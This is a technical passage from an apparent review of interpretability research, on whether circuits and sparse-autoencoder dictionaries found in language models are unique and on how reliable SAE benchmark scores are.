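They still argue that these edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. This is puzzling, because cutting a path once should already break it. They also split the task in two by the order of the names, separating "Mary and John … John" from "John and Mary … John". DiscoGP found working circuits for each task without any of the three edges. Whether there is an essential core therefore depends on whether we count this as one task or two.

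The three-edge circuit also shows how little a circuit needs to pass an accuracy test. The only edge into the attention head carries the content that the head passes on. Nothing reaches the parts of the head that determine where it attends, so it has to treat all the words alike. The circuit could still succeed by simply lowering each name's score according to how often the name appears, since the wrong name appears twice and the right name once. It would pass the test even if the full model used a much more sophisticated method, which it might.

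Circuits differ less under a stricter test. Chen and colleagues used another method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when a circuit only had to get the name right, and by 34% when it had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token. Much of the variety among circuits may therefore come from requiring them to reproduce only a small part of what the model does.

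Other methods also gave different circuits after changes that shouldn't matter. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the model's output, gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. EAP, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance, gave different circuits when they changed the names in the prompts.

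### Does a theorem guarantee more than one circuit?

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that large models should have several circuits for a task. It assumes that each edge $e$ adds a fixed amount $J_e(x)$ to the output on prompt $x$, so that the effect of a circuit is the sum of the effects of its edges. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output. For circuits with $s$ edges out of $E$, this happens when

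$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

The left side is the number of circuits. On the right, $B$ is the largest effect an edge can have, $\delta$ is the difference in output we are willing to ignore, and $D$ is the number of output values we compare across all prompts. A stronger version of the condition guarantees that the two circuits share few edges.

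It isn't clear that real tasks meet this condition. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, so there are fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits. The right side of the condition is at least $2^D$. If we compare the scores of two names on 100 prompts, $D$ is 200, and the condition fails. Dividing the model into finer edges, as in the experiments, would raise the limit on the number of circuits.

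Even when the condition holds, it shows only that two circuits behave like each other, and both could be wrong. The theorem therefore assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. The theorem explains how a model could have several accurate circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. In their copying task, a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. The letters stand for unrelated words, so the task stays the same whether the words are common or rare.

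They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control set drawn from all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

The models at first seemed to handle rare and common words differently. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Circuits for rare words were also bigger than those for common words in the four largest models.

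Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences did by taking the edges that appeared in all five conditions and adding the edges unique to one band. The unique edges helped almost as much on words from other bands as on words from their own. Between 81% and 97% of the benefit carried over, depending on the model, which suggests that the edges were not specialised. Only 1–2% of the unique edges appeared in all three runs on their own band, so most were probably there by chance.

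The edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance in every model except the smallest. Activations from one band also worked when copied into runs on another. The researchers call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

This negative result would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference. To check that they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, they first confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and their tests then detected the difference.

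For the copying task, "one mechanism described too finely" therefore fits most of the variation well. But the tests could miss small effects, and they did not cover differences between features inside a head or an MLP layer.

It is less clear whether the same explanation covers Chen and colleagues' circuits. In the copying task, nobody forced the circuits to differ, and they overlapped by 37% to 79%. The two GPT-2 circuits overlapped by only 4%. Their shared core suggests a partly common mechanism, but Chen and colleagues compared the circuits' accuracy and edges and did not swap internal activations between them.

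Good performance on new inputs can't show whether two circuits use the same mechanism, because different mechanisms can give the same output on every input, as the inequivalent schemes for multiplying 3×3 matrices do. Mathematicians who compare those schemes agree on which changes leave a scheme equivalent, but researchers who study circuits have no such agreement about mechanisms. They would need to decide, for example, whether a circuit that sends the same information through a different attention head still uses the same mechanism.

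The results also depend on which connections stay on during a test. Many studies keep every outgoing edge from each component in a circuit, even if the search selected only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Two quite different circuits could therefore both score well largely because of edges that belong to neither.

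### Does the circuit depend more on the task or on the method?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that estimate how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. We would expect the opposite if a circuit describes how a model does a task, because two methods should then broadly agree about the same task, and one method should give different circuits for different tasks.

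These circuits were sets of attention heads and whole MLP layers. Li and Subramani also built circuits from individual neurons. They tested both kinds in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each prompt, they took the top 10% of units as its circuit. The circuit for a task consisted of the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half of its prompts.

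They measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if most of the units for one prompt also belong to the circuit for the whole task. It is specific if switching it off hurts its own task more than switching off another task's circuit would. The table gives the median for consistency and the average difference in lost accuracy for specificity:

| Method | Units | Consistency | Specificity (percentage points) |
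|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| RelP | Heads and MLP layers | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| EAP-IG | Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| RelP | Neurons | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across prompts for the same task but hardly specific to that task. Switching off the addition circuit, for instance, harms an unrelated task about as much as switching off that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but different prompts for the same task use mostly different neurons. This pattern appears with both methods, even though they differ on which units belong in a circuit.

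Part of the overlap between tasks follows from the choice of units. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is 23 units. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, so a 23-unit circuit has to include most of the 26 MLP layers, whatever the task. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same algorithm for addition and science questions, since both tasks may need the same layers for different purposes.

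Some heads and MLP layers belonged to only one of the two circuits being compared, but most of these were not specific to that circuit's task either. Addition was the exception, since switching off the units found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

These results complicate the idea that circuits for the same task differ because they describe one mechanism too finely. A coarser description makes those circuits agree, but it also makes circuits for different tasks agree. A verifier that rewarded agreement between prompts would therefore favour coarse circuits, which contain little information about the task, and rewarding specificity instead would favour neuron-level circuits, which change from prompt to prompt.

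Researchers train SAEs to find units with a single meaning, called latents. Li and Subramani tested circuits of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and found them about as specific as circuits of neurons but only slightly more consistent. The test was preliminary and used one model and one published collection of SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds have partly different latents, so using another SAE would also have changed the units available for building circuits.

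### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

All these methods divide up what a network does on particular inputs. Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights. It looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few of them needed for any one input. Researchers can check the sum exactly, just as the Brent equations check a scheme for multiplying matrices. But many sets of components have the same sum. For example, a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged has the weights

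$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Both decompositions of the layer are exact, and both use two rank-1 components, the simplest kind possible. The weights alone give no reason to prefer one over the other.

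Depending on the inputs, one set can need fewer components per input than the other. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, each input needs just one of the components on the left but both of those on the right. If the two numbers are always equal or always opposite, the reverse is true. If the inputs point in every direction, neither set has an advantage. So even when a decomposition has to reproduce the weights exactly, its uniqueness depends on the inputs and on the rule for counting how many components each input needs.

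## When is a decomposition mathematically unique, and would uniqueness make it right?

A sparse decomposition is unique when each data point is an exact sum of a few directions, the directions differ enough from one another, and they occur in enough different combinations. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this since the early 2000s. Language model activations don't meet any of these conditions, so the theorems don't guarantee that two SAEs will agree. Even a unique decomposition may not describe how the network works.

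### When is the code unique?

The theorems concern the equation

$$x = Dz$$

The columns of the matrix $D$ are the directions in the dictionary. The code $z$ lists the amount of each direction, and most of its entries are zero. Even if we know $D$, many codes can produce the same $x$, and we want the one with the fewest active (nonzero) entries.

Whether only one code is the sparsest depends on a property of $D$ that Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, named the spark. It is the smallest number of columns that can cancel out, which means that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, comes to zero. In the coloured-shape example, the nine compound directions have a spark of 4, because

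$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square}$$

and no smaller set of them cancels. A picture containing a blue square and a red circle therefore has two codes, each with two active latents, even though the dictionary is the same.

A code with $k$ active entries is the only one that sparse if $k$ is less than half the spark. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a short proof. Suppose a different code $z'$, with $k'$ active entries, produces the same $x$. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the columns where $z$ and $z'$ differ cancel out, and there must be at least as many of them as the spark. But $z$ and $z'$ can differ in at most $k + k'$ places, so

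$$k + k' \ge \text{spark}(D)$$

If $k$ is less than half the spark, $k'$ must be more than half of it. For the nine compounds, half the spark is 2, so the theorem covers codes with one active latent but not two.

Unusually, checking a solution here can also show that no simpler one exists, unlike checking a matrix-multiplication scheme. Anyone who knows the spark can confirm that a code is the sparsest possible by counting its active entries. But finding the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code, and is easy only in special cases. For example, if the directions are random, the spark is almost certainly $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, and every code with up to $n/2$ active entries is unique.

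### When is the dictionary unique?

An SAE has to find the dictionary as well as the codes. The coloured shapes show why this sometimes has only one answer. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes by six independent directions, and the amount of each varies, so that some squares are a stronger blue than others. Every blue square then lies in the plane spanned by "blue" and "square". If the data contain blue squares, red squares, red circles, green circles, green triangles and blue triangles, they give six planes, and each of the six original directions lies along the line where two of those planes meet.

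Suppose six directions can rebuild every picture exactly, using two at a time. There are 15 ways to choose two directions out of six, so among 16 blue squares with different proportions of blue and square, at least two must use the same pair. That pair must span the whole blue-square plane. By the same argument, each of the six planes contains at least two of the new directions. No line lies in more than two of the planes, so this is possible only if each new direction lies in exactly two. The new directions must therefore be the original colours and shapes, because no other lines lie in two planes.

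So 96 pictures, 16 of each kind, determine the dictionary up to order and scale. This is a small case of a theorem in Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved an earlier version that ruled out only rival dictionaries that also met certain conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed those conditions on the rivals. Their theorem requires the true dictionary to have a spark greater than $2k$ and the data to cover every combination of $k$ directions many times.

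The varying amounts are essential. If every blue square contained blue and square in the same proportion, all blue squares would lie on one line, and a single "blue square" direction would rebuild them. This is why the compound dictionary worked so well in the original example.

The guarantee also weakens as the dictionary grows. With seven directions instead of six, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees only that five of them match the originals. Each further direction lowers that number by one, and it reaches zero at twelve. A dictionary of twelve can cover each of the six planes with its own arbitrary pair. An experimenter who doesn't know the true number of features and chooses a large dictionary to be safe therefore gives up some or all of the guarantee.

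Real data can still behave much as the theorems predict. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment on small patches of natural images, for which sparse coding usually finds a dictionary of edge-like patterns. Researchers randomly compressed the patches to half their size and learned a dictionary from the result. The new dictionary's directions looked like noise, but correlating the new codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns, so the codes had survived the compression.

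### Which conditions fail in a language model?

**Different enough directions.** One quick test for unique codes uses a dictionary's coherence, the largest cosine similarity between any two of its directions, ignoring sign. Codes with $k$ active latents are guaranteed to be unique if the coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia 160M with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active latents. To pass the test, these SAEs would need a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013. No dictionary of that size can achieve this, because any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.033. Learned dictionaries have a much higher coherence than this minimum, since feature splitting produces latents that point in similar directions.

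Failing this test doesn't prove that the codes are ambiguous. A random dictionary of the same size would have a spark of 769, so exact codes with up to 384 active latents would be unique. But small errors can break this uniqueness. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) note in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that the sparsest code is in general unstable when the data are noisy, but prove that it can be recovered stably if it is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

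**Varied combinations.** One condition that Nelson and colleagues use is that, for any given feature, two inputs can share that feature and no other. Features in text are correlated, so this condition can fail. For example, any two inputs containing the word "short" also share the feature "starts with S". The data then can't distinguish the direction for "short" from a mixture of the "short" and "starts with S" directions, and feature absorption produces such a mixture.

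The theorems also require an impossible amount of data. There are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096, and Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee requires more than that many examples of each combination it relies on. SAEs train on billions of activation vectors. Far fewer examples might be enough, but how many are needed is an open problem.

**Exact reconstruction.** Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows for some reconstruction error. If the error is small enough for every data point, the recovered directions are off by at most a fixed multiple of it. Above some limit, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, each data point might be one of several perpendicular directions of length one. If we accept errors of up to 0.71, we can replace two of the directions in the dictionary with their average and still stay within that limit. Top-k SAEs on GPT-2 leave about 11% of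 the variance unexplained, but that is an average, and the theorem requires a limit on the error for every activation vector.

A uniqueness theorem describes the solutions to a problem but doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach one. The SAE loss has many local optima. The encoder is also limited, because it computes each code with one matrix multiplication and a simple rule for which latents stay active. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the sparsest code in all cases, and an encoder this simple may miss it even with the right dictionary.

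### Three directions on a circle

For some data, even a better method wouldn't find a single best dictionary, because there isn't one. Suppose a network represents the hue of a colour as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the data are spread evenly around it. An SAE has three latents for this circle, with directions of length 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°, and it can't use a negative amount of any direction.

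The point at 0° needs one latent, with an amount of 1. The point at 60° needs two, each with an amount of 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

If we turn the whole set by 60°, the directions are at 60°, 180° and 300°. The point at 60° now needs only one latent, but the point at 0° needs two.

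Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly, so only the sparsity penalty could separate them. For a point at an angle $\theta$ past one of the directions, the amounts add up to $2\cos(\theta - 60°)$. The average over the circle, with angles in radians, is

$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi/3} 2\cos\left(\theta - \tfrac{\pi}{3}\right)d\theta = \frac{3\sqrt3}{\pi} \approx 1.65$$

This average is the same however far we turn the set. The number of active latents doesn't distinguish the rotations either, since it is two everywhere except at three points. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore have exactly the same loss, and neither more data nor better training would single one out. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply because it requires the number of active latents to be less than half the spark. Here two latents are active, and the spark is only 3 because any three directions in a plane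 are linearly dependent.

The tie depends on the hues being spread evenly around the circle. Suppose the circle instead represents the days of the week, with seven equally spaced points and seven latents. If each latent points at a day, the amounts add up to 1 for every day. If we turn the latents halfway towards the next day, each day needs two latents and the amounts add up to 1.11, so the loss is lower with one latent per day. Uneven data can also break the tie for hue. If the training text mentions red far more than other colours, the loss will be lower when a latent points at red. That would make the answer unique, but because of how often words appear in the training text, not because of how the network uses hue.

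### Curved concepts in real models

Language models do represent some concepts in this way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports smooth curved shapes, called manifolds, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as days of the week, colours, temperature and age. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the centre of one value to the centre of another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

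An SAE can represent a shape like this in two ways. It can capture the shape with a small, fixed group of latents that span the space containing it and are all active at every point, or it can tile the shape with latents that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and found a mixture of both, which they call dilution. The SAEs needed far more latents to reconstruct each shape than the shape has dimensions. For the shape that represents calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which fired every ten years.

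The sparsity penalty favors tiling. On the evenly spread circle, the amounts add up to 1.65 on average with three latents, 1.07 with seven and 1.02 with twelve. Enlarging the dictionary therefore keeps improving the score by cutting the circle into shorter stretches, even though the circle is a single object.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such shapes help explain why SAEs disagree across seeds, since different runs can settle on different but equally valid tilings. This can happen on a circle, but only very coarse tilings of a circle produce unmatched directions. If four or more latents are evenly spaced around it, each is within 45° of a latent in any rotated copy, which is close enough to pass the usual similarity threshold of 0.7. The two dictionaries would count as matching even though their latents cover different stretches. Shapes with more dimensions leave more room for disagreement.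 But the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found, such as the one for words starting with "Tor", don't obviously belong to a curved shape.

There may be one right answer to whether the network represents hue as a circle, but not to whether it has a feature at 120°. This resembles the finding that different runs reproduce the same subspace but divide it differently.

### Training SAEs to agree

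Song and colleagues, who found Top-k among the most consistent SAE designs they compared, argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test. If features change with every run, researchers have to relabel them each time, and circuits built from them are hard to replicate. Agreement also matters when outsiders can't inspect the training data, because a feature that keeps reappearing is less likely to be an accident of one run.

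They also give a theoretical reason for expecting Top-k SAEs to agree. The limit on active latents enforces sparsity, and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. Hillar and Sommer's theorem also requires that two different sparse codes never produce the same vector. This would hold if encoding $Dz$ returned $z$ for every sparse $z$, because the encoder can't return two different codes for one vector. With enough varied data, all runs would then agree up to order and scale.

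Song and colleagues measure agreement by the average similarity of matched latents, ignoring sign. This would be 1 if the theorem's conditions held exactly. On Pythia 160M they reached 0.80, with about 83% of pairs above 0.58, which is much better than the most pessimistic estimates of overlap. But training doesn't bring the error to zero, and it rewards the encoder for recovering codes only on activations that occur. The result shows that a well-tuned SAE can be fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that the SAE's dictionary is unique.

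#### The same directions with different codes

Two runs can also find the same directions and use them differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, there is always another encoder that reconstructs the data as accurately as the SAE's own but activates different latents on some inputs. For example, one encoder could represent the picture of a blue square and a red circle with the latents "blue square" and "red circle", and another with "blue circle" and "red square". A comparison of the dictionaries would still show perfect agreement.

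To measure this, Nelson and colleagues matched the latents of two runs and compared which ones were active on each input. They scored the overlap as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. They began with a Top-k SAE and added three changes, each on top of the last. The first allowed negative amounts, so that one latent could represent a direction and its opposite. The second penalised overlap between directions that are likely to be active together. The third replaced the simple encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. These are the results on Pythia 160M:

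| SAE design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative amounts allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty on overlap added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Two runs of the ordinary Top-k SAE have an overlap of 0.40, so they share only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical input, despite a high average similarity of 0.81. A researcher who explains an output by listing the active latents would therefore give a substantially different list after retraining. Allowing negative amounts raises the number of shared latents to about 31.

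The SAE design with the lowest error has the least agreement of the four, so choosing by error would mean choosing the least stable design. Yet the same design agreed almost perfectly on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, with a similarity of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem on real activations is mainly optimisation. But real activations, unlike the artificial data, may not be sums of a few fixed directions, in which case there may be no single dictionary for better training to find.

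They do prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same directions and codes if their errors are small, the data are varied enough, and directions that occur together are close to perpendicular. Unlike the spark, this last condition is easy to estimate because it involves only the combinations of latents that occur.

#### Restricting or enlarging the units

Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, restrict the dictionary by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real data points. Nelson and colleagues report that this made the directions more stable by the usual measure, though part of that stability may come from runs sharing their starting weights. Song and colleagues warn that the restriction may make the dictionary less expressive. The restriction also wouldn't settle the example of the circle, because every direction of length one on the circle is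 itself a data point and is therefore allowed.

Block-sparse featurizers, a 2026 design, use small groups of directions, called blocks, as their units and limit the number of active blocks rather than individual latents. A block of two directions can represent the whole circle of hues. Rotating those directions within their plane leaves the plane unchanged, so the rotation that made the circle ambiguous becomes a harmless change, like reordering.

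*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the design on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. The test gave the design favorable conditions, including twice as many blocks as features and the correct number of active blocks. On average, the best-matching block explained 77% of the variance in a feature's contribution, compared with 36% for a single latent in an SAE of the same size.

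They then trained the featurizer with ten different seeds. It recovered straight lines, spheres, helices and tori (doughnut shapes) almost every time, but its success on the other shapes varied with the seed. Every feature had its own block in at least one run, so none was impossible to recover. In other runs, two blocks split a feature between them, usually along nearly perpendicular directions. Giving the featurizer exactly as many blocks as features didn't prevent this.

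Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete until one takes over the whole feature. On a harder version of the data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. But with three directions in every block, one block sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated straight features, and their attempts to train blocks of mixed sizes failed. In real image models, most features were still split across several blocks. Larger units remove one source of ambiguity, but the experimenter has to choose their size.

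### Would a unique answer be the right one?

Even if a method returned the same dictionary every time, that wouldn't show that the network uses it. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. If the variances all differ, as they usually do, the result is unique up to sign, and there is no seed or dictionary size to choose. Barez and colleagues trace PCA's use on the hidden states of neural networks back to 1991, yet few researchers take its components to be the network's features.

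A small example shows why. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" by perpendicular directions, and the two amounts have the same variance $v$ and a positive correlation $\rho$. The principal components are

$$\frac{\text{blue} + \text{square}}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{with variance } (1+\rho)v, \qquad \frac{\text{blue} - \text{square}}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{with variance } (1-\rho)v$$

If there is any correlation, PCA with enough data returns these two mixtures every time, so it is reliably wrong. If the correlation is exactly zero, the variances are equal and PCA's answer is ambiguous, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane are as good as any others.

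PCA is unique because it requires perpendicular directions ordered by variance, but we have no obvious reason to expect a network's features to be organised that way. Sparsity is a more plausible requirement, since superposition works only if few features are active at once. It is still an assumption about the network, though, and the simplest description of a computation can be unique even if the computation is done another way. Strassen's seven-product scheme for multiplying 2×2 matrices is unique up to symmetry, but many devices use the standard eight multiplications. Separate training runs can also make the same mistake. The sparsity penalty rewards every SAE for absorbing a "starts with S" feature into a "short" feature, and if they all did this, comparing them would not reveal the error.

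Song and colleagues reply with artificial data, where they can compare agreement between runs with recovery of the known features. In their first test, each data point combined 3 of 16 known directions in an 8-dimensional space, and the SAEs had 16 latents. Top-k SAEs recovered the known directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the older design with a sparsity penalty. During training, agreement between runs rose with recovery and reached a similar level. Both were lower in a test with 80 latents for 800 features, where recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60.

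They conclude that agreement is a useful substitute for recovery when nobody knows the true features, and that low agreement suggests the SAEs haven't found a well-defined set of features. This is a reasonable rule for comparing SAEs, but runs with spare latents can disagree even when each recovers the known features well, as in their test with 160 latents for 80 features.

High agreement is harder to interpret, because the artificial data were sparse sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume. When that assumption holds, runs that agree have probably found the true features. The experiments can't show whether the same is true for a language model, where the assumption is in doubt. High agreement also doesn't imply recovery for every method. On the 16-feature data, PCA would give the same eight components in every run, so its agreement score would be a perfect 1, but it would miss at least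 half of the features.

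## Can today's scores reject a wrong decomposition?

Nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model, so researchers can't test whether a score accepts it. But they can build decompositions they know are wrong and check whether the score rejects them. If it accepts even one, it is not sound. Several common scores fail this test, though not all on the same decompositions.

### What the scores measure

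Many researchers compare SAEs using SAEBench, a public collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes it as the de facto standard, and he is one of its authors. These are the main scores in use:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces |
| Sparsity | How many latents are active at a time |
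| Loss recovered | How well the network predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction |
| Explanation score | How well a short description of a latent predicts when it fires |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one or a few latents identify a concept, such as a profession |
| Concept removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes one concept and spares others |
| Causal editing | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a thing and spares others |

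Loss recovered compares three values of the network's next-token loss:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3 with the original activations, 10 when they are all set to zero, and 3.7 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 6.3 of the 7 points, or 90%.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) computes an explanation score in two steps. First, a language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". Then a second copy of the model reads the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

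A high score doesn't require a precise description. The 50 texts that don't activate the latent are chosen at random, so if a latent activates only on the name "Einstein", the description "physics" would probably still score well.

### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training began. In others, Heap and colleagues replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, except that some of these copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

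The control gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

On Pythia 6.9B, explanation scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. The random copies' reconstruction scores were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

A likely reason is that a random network passes on structure from its input. Suppose the embeddings are sparse sums of some directions, $x = Dz$. If a layer multiplies them by a random matrix $W$, the result is

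$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change but the amounts $z$ stay the same, so an SAE trained on the output can still find latents that fire on particular words. Real layers also include a nonlinear step. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such a step also preserve sparse structure and may add to it. They did not determine whether preserving or adding structure matters more in the random transformers.

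The explanations of these latents may well be true. If a latent in a random network fires on the word "short", then "fires on the word 'short'" describes it correctly and should score well. But a high score doesn't support the claim that the network has learned anything about the word, because a network that has learned nothing scores about as well.

Another measure does separate the cases. Heap and colleagues took the texts that activate each latent most strongly and calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

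$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random copies, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

Entropy can't replace the explanation score, because it was also high in the control, where the latents were responding to noise. Together, the two measures separate all three cases. Latents in the random copies are easy to explain but fire on only a few different tokens, those in the control fire on many but are impossible to explain, and those in the later layers of a trained model can both fire on many and be explainable. Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a preliminary measure of abstractness, but a latent can fire on many tokens without being abstract.

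The explanation score is better at distinguishing trained from random networks when the models are small. Bricken and colleagues found that it could do so for a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random copies of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so we don't know what happens in much bigger ones.

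### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the directions are random and never change, so only the encoder learns which latents to activate.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
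- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds at which latents fire and what they add to the reconstruction.

The table gives results for Batch Top-k SAEs with an average of 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
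| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare each score with the baseline that did best on it. The frozen decoder came closest on probing and the soft-frozen one on causal editing. No single baseline came close on everything, and the baselines explained significantly less variance than trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons across two SAE designs and three layers. Probing scores differed significantly in 21 of the 30 comparisons, and causal editing scores in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the others may have missed real differences.

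Some of the ties on causal editing are weak evidence about SAEs. The score is the average of two parts: whether an edit changes the intended fact (e.g. which country Paris is in) and whether it leaves other facts alone (e.g. which language people speak there). An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. When even a working SAE scores so close to 0.5, the test can reject few wrong decompositions. The Gemma result in the table, where the trained SAE scores 0.720, is better evidence.

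### How wrong is a nearly random direction?

The soft-frozen SAE is the most troubling case because it did well on every score. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting close enough to a given feature to reach it, so the SAE's latents can't point directly at the network's features.

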